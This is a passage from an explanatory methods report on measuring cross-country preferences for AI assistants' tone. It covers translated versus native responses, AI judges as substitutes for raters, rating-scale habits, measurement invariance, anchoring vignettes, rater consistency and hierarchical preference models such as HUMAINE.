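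The 41% doesn't mean that only 41% of people like models' responses. Americans picked Llama's default response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Choosing at random would give 25%. The main analysis left these choices out because the default usually expressed the same values as one of the other responses, which gave those values an extra chance of being chosen. With the defaults included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

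Leaving out so many choices also makes individual scores unreliable. About 14 of the 20 requests a person saw concerned the two dimensions, or seven for each if split equally. After the defaults were removed, a typical American had about three choices left per dimension. Someone choosing at random could easily get an extreme score from three choices, so the published scores exaggerate how much people differ. Each model's score was an average over many more requests, which makes models look more alike than people even if the models' values vary just as much.

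The researchers also measured how varied the models' responses were, which doesn't depend on people's scores. Developers usually generate responses for people to compare by asking one or more models the same thing several times. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses made this way included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably produce more varied values. But when the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once that represented "diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

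These differences affect what a model can learn from people's choices. The researchers had GPT-4o play a person with traditional values and choose among responses to PRISM's requests, then trained a small Llama model on those choices. When the responses came from a single model in the usual way, the trained Llama's answers beat the original Llama's for traditional values 49% of the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to 56% with PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models, and to 81% with responses that one model had written to differ from one another.

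The study was about values, not tone, so its percentages don't measure how often models offer a blunt response or a formal one. But researchers studying tone also need to check that the responses cover the range people might want. They can ask a model for a blunt, a neutral and a warm version of the café feedback, then have a few people in each country confirm that they can tell the versions apart.

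Deliberately varied responses may sound exaggerated, and people who reject an exaggeratedly blunt answer might still like a plain one. Community Alignment kept the model's default response alongside three varied ones in the first round of each conversation. Including the default in a tone study would show whether people prefer any of the alternatives to what they get now.

### Translating responses or writing new ones

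To compare countries, a researcher can translate the same responses into every language or have a model write new ones in each. Whitehouse and colleagues compared six multilingual datasets, only one of which used translated responses.

New responses are closer to what users would get, but, as in the ten-country chatbot study, their ratings reflect both the rater's taste and the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude was warmer in Hindi than in English, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that some models expressed more traditional and survival-oriented values in Hindi. When the researchers asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the English version praised Wikipedia's inclusivity and role in civic engagement, while the Hindi version emphasised that it is free, neutral and time-saving.

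Differences like these can distort a comparison of tastes in tone. Suppose raters in the United States and India value warmth equally, with a γ of 0.5 for each step of warmth. The two English responses to the café plan are one step apart, so the warmer one wins 62% of the votes. The model makes the warm response warmer in Hindi, so the two Hindi responses are two steps apart and the warmer one wins 73%. The raters in India then appear to value warmth more, although γ is the same for both groups.

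Translation removes most of this problem, but translators can't always keep the tone the same. To translate "You have left out staff costs" into French, a translator must choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", and using "vous" in the warm response may make it sound distant. Translated text can also sound foreign, which raters may dislike whatever its tone.

One solution is to use responses originally written in each language. A model writes one pair in English and another in Hindi, and translators put each pair into the other language. If Americans and Indians agree about both pairs, but both groups favour the warm response more in the pair written in Hindi, the likely cause is that the model behaves differently in the two languages. If the two groups disagree about both pairs, a difference in taste is more likely, though the translations may still have changed the tone.

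### Whether an AI model can replace the raters

Recruiting raters in many countries is slow and expensive, while asking an AI model to answer as a Brazilian or Japanese person costs almost nothing. Researchers already use AI judges to rate responses, so a model could perhaps also replace human raters from a particular country.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models from 2024 and early 2025. They changed only the format, reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. A model could therefore seem closest to Germany in one format and to Nigeria in another.

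People's answers also depend on how a survey presents the options, and the experiment compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how much the same changes would shift people's answers. But the models also did badly when Khan and colleagues told them which country to represent. On average, their answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had tuned using examples of real answers reduced this to 1.9 times. The answers of people in another country would usually have been closer to Nigerians' answers than those of a model asked to answer as a Nigerian.

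Those questions were about opinions, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested something closer to tone. It had 23 models rate how polite emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive online comments were, then compared their ratings with people's. When the models weren't given a description of a rater, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people.

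Telling models whom to represent often pushed them towards a stereotype. Asian raters scored the emails 0.027 below average for politeness on a scale from 0 to 1, but models trained to follow instructions raised their politeness scores by 0.029 when told to answer as an Asian person. For politeness, only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved the models in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance. The texts were all in English, so the study doesn't show how models would imitate people who speak other languages.

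An AI judge that works for one community can fail for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities scored illustrated AI stories from 0 to 100 for how well the stories fitted their culture, and five AI judges scored the same stories. The judges' scores followed people's closely for the Luo of Kenya, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, and fairly closely for the Hausa of Nigeria. For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no correlation was statistically significant. For the Xichangana of Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than people's. A company that checked its judge only with Luo raters might trust it everywhere and wrongly conclude that the stories suited people in Mozambique very well.

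AI judges are also worse at recognising some aspects of manner than others. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and AI judges rated the same 300 responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for how guarded a response was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Agreement was much higher when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model, so an AI judge may be able to rank models by some traits even if it often misjudges single responses.

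The strongest evidence for AI judges comes from studies with detailed instructions. In *CURE* (2025), an AI judge and three trained people used the same grading guide to rate 400 responses to questions about cultural norms, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.81. But following a guide is different from saying what one likes, for AI judges and people alike. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a study in Singapore, an AI judge agreed with people fairly well about which response better expressed certain values, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.32 on the more subjective question of how well a response suited a persona.

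Training an AI judge on people's ratings improves its agreement with them. The untrained judges Whitehouse and colleagues tested picked the response people preferred, or correctly called a tie, at most 59% of the time. After training on ratings in 47 language varieties, one judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when the researchers used a trained judge to improve another model, that model improved more according to AI evaluators than according to people.

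A trained judge can reduce the number of ratings a study needs, but it can't replace the raters, because it learns a group's taste from them. Some people in every group still have to rate responses it wasn't trained on, so that the researcher can check its scores for each group. AI judges are more useful for preparing the study. In all five of the survey's languages, GPT-4o correctly identified which of two responses better expressed a given value 80% to 91% of the time. A judge that passed a similar test for tone could check whether thousands of responses cover a good range of warmth and bluntness, and people could then say which they prefer.

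## Making ratings from different countries comparable

When people in several countries rate the same responses, each country's average reflects people's habits in using the scale as well as their opinions, which complicates comparisons between countries.

### Habits in using a rating scale

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes four response styles: agreeing regardless of the question, disagreeing regardless of the question, choosing the ends of the scale, and choosing the middle. In Harzing's earlier survey of 26 countries, people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more than people in Northern and Western Europe. People in Japan agreed least and chose the middle most often.

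A survey of opinions can't fully separate how people use a rating scale from what they think, because Japanese respondents may have agreed less with those particular statements. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by having 2,965 students rate how conscientious 30 invented people were, using the same descriptions in every country. The researchers set aside neutral answers and calculated what share of the rest were at either end of a five-point scale.

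Students chose the ends of the scale 49% of the time in Hong Kong, 56% in South Korea, 58% in Germany, 59% in Japan, 67% in the United States and 72% in Changchun, a city in north-eastern China. The lowest and highest figures both came from Chinese samples, which is evidence against a single "East Asian" style. Language doesn't explain the differences either, since students in Beijing used the same translation as those in Hong Kong and chose the ends 64% of the time. Differences between the samples accounted for only 8.2% of the variation in how often students chose the ends, and most of the rest was between students in the same place.

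Extreme answers push an average away from the middle of the scale. Suppose that in two countries, 75% of people like the warm response to the café plan and 25% dislike it. If everyone in the first country chooses 5 or 1, the average is 4.0. If everyone in the second chooses 4 or 2, it is 3.5, even though opinions are the same. Real samples differ less. With the shares of extreme answers found in Changchun and Hong Kong, the averages would be about 3.86 and 3.75.

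A tenth of a point can change the order of countries with similar averages, but it can't explain a large gap. In the ten-country chatbot experiment, the two sets of countries differed by about 0.7 points in how humanlike they rated the AI. Even a difference in extreme answering as large as the one between Hong Kong and Changchun would have raised the lower average only from 3.29 to about 3.33. A general tendency to give high numbers could explain more of the gap, because it would raise every rating instead of stretching ratings away from the middle.

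Researchers disagree about how often response styles change a study's conclusions. The students in the 20-country study also rated their own conscientiousness, and average ratings were higher in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.71 with national income). After Mõttus and colleagues adjusted for response styles, the correlation weakened to −0.33. But their adjustment removes any difference between countries that is correlated with extreme answers, whether or not the extreme answers caused it, so it may have removed some real differences too.

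In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed a 45-country survey in which people's ratings of their experience of love seemed to rise with a country's development and then fall. When they adjusted for people's tendency to choose extreme answers, the curve was about half as strong and might not have existed. However, in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) studied more than 5,000 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States and found only small differences in response style, which generally didn't affect comparisons of averages. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several adjustments and checking whether the conclusion still holds. That seems wise for ratings of tone, where differences between countries are often small.

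A longer scale makes ratings from different countries slightly more comparable. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared five-point and seven-point scales in 16 countries. On the seven-point scale, middle answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and answers at the ends from 28.2% to 23.2%. Some of this is arithmetic, since someone answering at random would choose the middle of five points 20% of the time and the middle of seven points 14%. The two scales were also used by different students, several years apart. Differences between countries in how often people agreed shrank less than differences in how often they chose the middle or the ends.

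Translated scale labels can also differ in strength. In a study cited by Harzing and colleagues, people rated the strength of such words numerically. "Good" scored 74 and "very good" 87 in English, but their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who chooses the equivalent of "good" may therefore mean something stronger than an English speaker who chooses "very good". Harzing found that countries look more alike when everyone answers in English than when people answer in their own languages, so using English for everyone doesn't solve the problem. Nearly all the comparisons in PRISM were in English, so its data may understate how much countries differ.

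### What has to match before averages can be compared

A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the idea to argue that a human personality test may not measure personality when an AI model takes it. The same condition applies to people in different countries who rate an assistant. For each question, the usual model is

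rating = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ (xi) is the quality the researcher wants to measure, such as how warm a rater finds a response. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the rating rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept, α (alpha), is the expected rating when ξ is zero, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the rating.

Suppose raters say how friendly, caring and encouraging a response is, and the researcher treats all three answers as signs of warmth. The researcher then checks in steps how much of the model is the same in each country:

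| What is the same in each country | What the researcher can compare |
|---|---|
| Structure: the same questions belong together | Whether people group these qualities in the same way |
| Structure and loadings | How much warmer people find one response than another |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Countries' average ratings |

Structure can differ between countries if the researcher adds a question about politeness. People in one country may rate the friendliest responses as the most polite, while people in another choose the most formal ones. The politeness question then measures warmth only in the first country.

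Suppose the structure is the same, and the friendliness question has a loading of 0.8 in both countries but an intercept of 2.0 in country A and 1.4 in country B. People in both countries find the warm response equally warm (ξ = 3) and the blunt one equally blunt (ξ = 1). People in country A rate them 4.4 and 2.8 on average, while people in country B rate them 3.8 and 2.2. A researcher who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that people in country B find both responses less friendly. But the gap between the two responses is 1.6 in both countries, so comparing the gaps would correctly show that the change of tone had the same effect. If the loading in country B were 0.4, the gap there would be 0.8, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the change of tone had less effect in country B.

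To test for invariance, a statistician first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then requires the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts as well. If the model fits the ratings clearly worse after either change, invariance fails at that step. The test compares answers to several questions about the same quality, so it won't work for a study that asks only "How warm was the assistant?"

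A scale can pass all three steps and still mislead if every question shifts together. If all the loadings are 0.8 and all the intercepts are 0.6 lower in country B, the ratings look the same as if people there found every response 0.75 units less warm. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, make a related criticism of methods that check each question against the average of the others, because they assume the others are sound. A researcher who suspects a general shift needs a reference point outside the questions.

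### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues address this by asking people to rate themselves and then rate several imaginary people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in the vignette ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

The researchers tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. They asked each person how much say they had in getting their government to deal with issues that interested them. The possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". In one vignette, a woman without clean drinking water joins her neighbours in supporting an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks likely to win. In another, a man without clean water can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares and suffers in silence.

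The Chinese participants rated their own say in government higher than did the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Comparing these self-ratings with the participants' ratings of the vignettes reversed the result. King and colleagues recorded where each person's self-rating fell among that person's vignette ratings: below the lowest one, level with it, between it and the next, and so on. Five vignettes give eleven possible positions. About 40% of the Chinese participants rated themselves below the man who suffers in silence.

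There is no independent measure of political influence to check this against, but eyesight can be measured with an eye chart. Slovakians saw substantially better than Chinese people on the chart, although the two groups' ratings of their own eyesight suggested the opposite. Adjusting those ratings with vignettes gave the same ranking as the eye chart.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, someone needs more evidence of influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to give a stranger that rating. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the researcher is measuring. It fails if readers in one country think the woman's influence comes from the election and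 readers in another think it comes from personal connections.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Its test of vignette equivalence used ratings from 9,375 people about moving around and from 8,788 about memory and learning. Participants nearly always put the vignettes in the intended order but disagreed about how far apart the vignettes were. Vignette equivalence held within some countries but failed between countries.

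Response consistency was harder to test because the researchers needed to know how healthy people really were. They measured the walking speed, grip strength and memory of a few hundred people in Ghana, South Africa and India, and used the results to check whether people applied the same standards to themselves as to the vignettes. People applied different standards, and Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not be used to adjust ratings between these countries.

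That conclusion may be too strong. With thousands of participants, a test can detect violations too small to matter, and adjusted ratings may still be more accurate than unadjusted ones. Walking speed and grip strength also don't capture everything that makes it hard to get around. But the study gives good reason to test the assumptions before relying on vignettes. Hu, Lee and colleagues also say that the assumptions often fail, in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022).

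### Using an anchor for AI responses

Researchers can apply the same idea to AI responses by having everyone rate a shared anchor response. Suppose raters in country A give a new response an average of 5.8 out of 7 and the anchor 5.5, while raters in country B give the new response 4.9 and the anchor 4.6. Both groups rate the new response 0.3 points above the anchor, so measuring from the anchor removes the 0.9-point gap between the countries.

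One anchor can correct for a country that gives lower numbers across the board, but not for one that uses a narrower range. For that, the researcher needs a second anchor. Suppose it is a poor response, which country A rates 2.5 and country B rates 3.6. King and colleagues give a simple formula that places a rating in relation to two anchors:

position = (rating − lower anchor) / (higher anchor − lower anchor)

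The lower anchor scores 0 and the higher anchor scores 1. The new response scores (5.8 − 2.5) / (5.5 − 2.5) = 1.1 in country A and (4.9 − 3.6) / (4.6 − 3.6) = 1.3 in country B. Relative to the anchors, country B likes the response more than country A does, although country B's original rating was lower. The anchors can't help if most raters choose the top of the scale for everything, as many Chinese participants did in the emoji experiment.

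Response consistency may be less of a problem here than in health surveys, because comparing two AI responses is more natural than comparing oneself with a stranger. But vignette equivalence is a much bigger problem if the ratings are about tone.

Suppose the new response and the first anchor are both warm. People in the two countries use the scale in exactly the same way, but those in country A like warm responses more and rate both 0.9 points higher. The ratings are the same as before: 5.8 and 5.5 in country A, and 4.9 and 4.6 in country B. Subtracting the anchor's rating again removes the gap between the countries, but this time the gap was a real difference in taste, which the researcher wanted to measure. The researcher can't tell from these four ratings which explanation is right.

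A better anchor for satisfaction would describe a user instead of showing another response. For example, raters could read that Ana found the assistant's feedback useful and would change nothing about it, while Ben gave up halfway through and asked a friend. They would then rate Ana's and Ben's satisfaction on the same scale they use for their own. A rater who dislikes warm responses can still see that Ana is happy with hers. The researcher would have to check that raters in each country understood the descriptions the same way, but the raters would not need to prefer the same tone.

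Another option is to anchor the scale with responses whose accuracy can be checked. An accountant can confirm that one response to the café plan identifies both of the plan's problems and that another misses the staff costs. Raters' accuracy scores for these responses would then show how they use the scale for accuracy, though they may use it differently for liking. Mõttus and colleagues found that rating habits carry over only partly from one kind of rating to another. Students' use of the ends of the scale when rating the invented people correlated at only 0.26 with their use of the ends when rating themselves. For the averages of the 22 samples, the correlation was 0.71, so this kind of adjustment is safer for comparing countries than for comparing individuals.

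### Strict raters and questions that change meaning

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate how strict each rater is instead of relying on a few anchors. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one to study AI models that rate hate speech. With s for a rater's severity, the model is

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − s − τ

P(k) is the probability that a rater chooses category k, and P(k − 1) is the probability that they choose the category just below it. θ (theta) is how hateful the comment is. δ (delta) is how hard it is for a comment to get a high rating on the question. It varies by question because a comment has to be much worse to count as genocidal than as disrespectful. τ (tau) is how hard it is to move up from category k − 1 to category k.

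The same formula can describe ratings of warmth. Suppose θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for the step from 4 to 5. Among raters who choose 4 or 5, the formula predicts that 62% of those with a severity of 0 will choose 5, compared with 38% of those with a severity of 1. The model can therefore predict different ratings from two people who see the same warmth in a response.

To estimate severity, the researcher needs raters to judge some of the same responses. For the hate-speech scale, 11,143 people rated about 50,000 comments, and more than 200 people rated each of 70 shared comments. If Brazilians rated only responses in Portuguese and Germans rated only responses in German, low German ratings could be due to stricter raters or worse responses. Both groups could instead rate translations of the same responses, which would provide the overlap if the translations kept the tone.

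Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on this human scale. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the typical person did. Their strictness varied by question, which a single severity score for each model would have hidden. The models were especially ready to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less ready to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

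The researchers also found that raters can agree closely while using a scale badly. The AI models' agreement on the violence question was 0.758, where 1 is perfect, but the steps between the question's five answers were out of order. On a working scale, each step up should be harder to reach than the last. High agreement among raters in one country therefore does not prove that they use the points of the scale as the researcher intended.

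The study compared AI models with people, using mostly English comments, and did not compare countries. Applying its method to tone raises the same problem as the warm anchor. If Germans rate warm responses low because they dislike warmth, the method will treat part of their taste as severity.

One way around this is to let a group's severity vary with the kind of response, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for comments about different groups of people. Suppose country B rates warm responses 0.9 points lower than country A does, but blunt responses only 0.3 points lower. Strictness alone should lower both by about the same amount. The 0.6-point difference between the two gaps suggests that people in country B value warmth, relative to bluntness, less than people in country A do. The ratings still can't show whether people in country B like responses less in general or are just stricter.

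A question can also behave differently from the others in one country or language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for such questions in two translated tests taken by more than 100 AI models, one of mathematics in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in seven. For each language, they put the results on the same scale as the English ones, using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty was most stable across languages. They then checked whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English.

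The problem lay in particular questions rather than whole languages. The order of difficulty of the mathematics questions was fairly similar between German and Russian, with a correlation of 0.72, but much less so between French and Telugu, at 0.19. In the general knowledge test, questions about science and medicine kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions about business, the humanities and other subjects. Questions about tone might be even less stable, since they have no correct answer to keep their meaning the same across languages.

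A researcher studying tone could use the same method on people's ratings. If two countries give similar ratings for friendliness and encouragement but quite different ones for politeness, the politeness question probably means something different in each. Leaving it out would make the overall warmth scores more comparable. But a disagreement about what counts as polite may be one of the study's most useful findings, so the researcher should report that question separately. The method also misleads when most of the questions shift in the same direction, because the few that haven't shifted will look like the faulty ones.

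### What pairwise comparisons fix

Pairwise comparisons avoid many of these problems, because raters don't have to choose a number or decide how good "very good" is.

Harzing and colleagues tested something similar by having business students in 20 countries rank their three favourite solutions to problems at work and rate how important various features of a job were to them. The researchers then grouped countries with similar answers. The groups based on rankings matched earlier research on culture more closely than those based on ratings. In the rankings, for example, Canada, Ireland, Britain and the United States formed a tight group. But the students ranked and rated different things, so the questions about work problems may simply have revealed cultural differences better.

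If raters can declare a tie, response styles can affect comparisons too. Suppose people in two countries compare a warm response with a blunt one. In country A, 60% choose the warm response, 30% choose the blunt one and 10% declare a tie. In country B, where people are more reluctant to take sides, the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, as it did in RSI Arena, the warm response gets 65% in country A and 60% in country B. On the usual leaderboard scale, it leads by 108 points in country A and 70 in country B. Reporting ties separately would show that people who took sides preferred the warm response by two to one in both countries.

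Careless voting also makes preferences look weaker. If 64% of attentive raters prefer the warm response, it leads by 100 Elo points. If a fifth of the votes in another country are random clicks, the warm response gets about 61% of the votes there and leads by only 79 points, even if attentive raters have the same tastes. A researcher can detect this by showing people some pairs twice and comparing how often each country's raters choose differently the second time.

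People can still mean different things by "better". Asking "Which is more polite?" is more specific, but "polite" has to be translated, and people may apply it differently even in the same language. One French rater might consider the response with "vous" more polite because it is formal, while another finds it cold and chooses the one with "tu". Also asking which response is more formal would show that both raters noticed the same difference in formality but disagree about what is polite.

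Votes also don't record how good the responses are or how strongly each person prefers one to the other, so separate country leaderboards can't show that people in one country are happier with AI models than people in another.

A researcher can recover some of this by asking after each vote whether the rater would be content to receive either response. A yes-or-no question has no midpoint or extremes for raters to favour, but people in some countries may still say yes more readily. Asking the same question about Ana and Ben would help show whether they do.

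## Telling real group differences from noise

Even when raters in every country use a question the same way, they disagree with each other, and two countries' averages are almost never identical. A researcher has to find out how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, and whether the gap between two countries is larger than chance alone would produce.

### Why raters disagree

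Raters may disagree about the responses to the café plan because some clicked without reading, because "better" is vague, or because they like different tones. One round of votes isn't enough to tell which. Asking the same people again helps, because someone who likes blunt feedback will probably choose it again next week, while someone who clicks at random will choose the same response only about half the time.

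Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split people's judgments into parts, which shows why repeats are necessary. For ratings of tone, a simplified version is

rating = average opinion of the response + rater's strictness + rater's taste + momentary error

A rater's taste is how much more or less they like a particular response than others do, after allowing for how strictly they rate overall. Momentary error comes from things like tiredness and distraction. If everyone rates each response only once, a surprisingly high rating could be due to either. When people rate the responses again, their tastes should stay the same but their errors will change.

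Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, suggest looking at both kinds of agreement together:

| | Raters agree with each other | Raters disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | The question is clear and people share an opinion | People have different lasting opinions |
| Raters change their answers | Rare, unless everyone's opinion has shifted | Raters were careless, or the question was vague or hard |

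In one study, 16 Americans labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, for example as offensive or not. Two different people gave a text the same label 67% of the time, and one person gave it the same label both times 74% of the time. People disagreed with themselves almost as often as with each other, even though the researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about. Two researchers also sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but they often sorted the same text differently, and the categories had no clear relation to how often raters agreed.

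Preferences between AI responses can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally called a response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could explain that difference, but it makes sense that weak preferences would change more often.

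In other studies, raters disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two AI responses were. Their agreement about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect. But when they rated some pairs again, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but it suggests that people were applying different standards rather than guessing.

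Some ratings don't express an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM data who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because people give them when asked but have no settled view.

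Repeat ratings don't show when raters interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own ratings next week, so they will seem to have different tastes when they are answering different questions. Asking some raters to explain their choices would reveal this.

The test researchers use to identify and drop unreliable raters can affect the results. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that methods that treat the majority's answer as correct can discard the valid opinions of minorities. If most raters like the warm response, such a method would classify people who consistently prefer the blunt one as careless. Checking whether raters agree with themselves is fairer, but it can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from a study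 of harmful requests, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests, because consistent raters tended to consider requests more harmful. It's safest to choose the test in advance and publish the results with and without the dropped raters.

### What an agreement score measures

Many studies report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement raters show with the disagreement expected by chance:

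alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For votes, observed disagreement is how often two raters disagree about the same pair of responses. Expected disagreement is how often two votes drawn at random from all the votes, regardless of pair, would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives a common rule of thumb that researchers need an alpha of at least 0.667 to draw conclusions from the data.

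By this rule, most data on tone would count as useless. Suppose raters see many pairs of warm and blunt responses, and 64% choose the warm one in every pair. Two raters disagree about a pair 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46% of the time. Two votes drawn at random from all the pairs differ equally often, so alpha is 0. But every rater may have a firm preference, and with enough raters the 64% is an accurate and useful result.

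If 90% of raters choose the warm response for personal requests and 38% do for business requests, with equal numbers of each type of request, the overall share is still 64%. But observed disagreement falls to 33% and alpha rises to 0.29, because raters now agree to some extent about in which pairs the warm response is better. Alpha therefore measures whether raters distinguish between the pairs in the same way, not whether their preferences are real.

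Alpha can also be unstable when almost everyone gives the same answer. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives an example in which three people judge each of six items. Changing one answer lowers the average share of raters who gave an item's most popular answer from 94% to 89%, but lowers alpha from 0.7 to 0.24.

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) argue that researchers should compare agreement within groups with agreement between them instead of relying on a fixed threshold. They had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur say which emotions they saw in videos of faces, and measured agreement with a statistic similar to alpha. For awe, agreement was only about 0.12 within Mexico City and within Budapest, and 0.082 between them. Dividing 0.082 by the typical agreement within the two cities, 0.119, gives 0.69, which is roughly how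 closely their average ratings would match if each city had enough raters to remove the noise. Individuals disagreed a lot about awe, but on average raters in the two cities mostly saw it in the same videos.

Contentment showed the opposite pattern, with agreement of 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but about zero between them. A researcher who checked each city separately would have seen fairly good agreement in both and might have combined the ratings, even though people in the two cities saw contentment in different faces.

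But this comparison can miss a simple difference in taste. If, in every pair, 90% of raters in one country and 38% in another choose the warm response, agreement is zero both within each country and between them. The researcher also has to compare the countries' averages.

### Overall scores and group departures

Separate scores for each country are unreliable when they are based on few raters. Combining all the votes gives one reliable score but hides the differences between countries. A hierarchical model is a compromise that jointly estimates an overall score and how much each country differs from it.

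Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, explain how such a model pulls the groups' estimates towards the overall one, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple case,

estimated departure = measured departure × τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ (tau) is the typical size of a group's true departure, s is the spread of ratings within a group and n is the number of raters. Suppose τ is 0.2 points and s is 1.2, and a country's raters score the warm response 0.5 points above the overall average. The model estimates a departure of 0.23 points if the country has 30 raters and 0.45 if it has 300, because a gap of 0.5 is much less likely to be due to chance with 300 raters.

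The model estimates τ from the differences between groups, so it works poorly with only two or three countries. It can also make a small group with unusual tastes look ordinary. An estimate near the average may mean that a country's tastes are typical or that the study has too little data to tell, so researchers should publish each estimate with its margin of error.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the study of 23,404 Britons and Americans mentioned earlier, used a hierarchical model as part of a method called HUMAINE. Each person picked a topic and sent the same messages to two of 28 AI models at once. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall quality.

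For each question, AI model A has an overall score, θ_A (theta), and adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, which add up to u_A. Model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments combined from having more influence than one would alone. Suppose A leads by 0.20 overall, but one rater's three adjustments add up to 0.52 in favour of B. Then η (eta) is 0.20 − 0.52/√3 = −0.10, so the model predicts that this rater will prefer B.

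The probabilities of each outcome are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν makes the probabilities add up to 1, and ν (nu) is how readily people declare ties. Without ties, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2η. In the earlier example of ties in two countries, people who took sides preferred the warm response by two to one in both, but 10% declared a tie in country A and 40% did in country B. Both countries have an η of 0.35, but ν is 0.24 in country A and 1.41 in country B. The formula can therefore separate people's preference from their willingness to express it.

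HUMAINE fits a separate ν for each question but not for each group. If one group declares more ties than another, the model may treat some of the extra ties as evidence of a weaker preference. This probably matters little for the groups in HUMAINE, whose tie rates were similar, but a study of many countries should let ν vary by country.

### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

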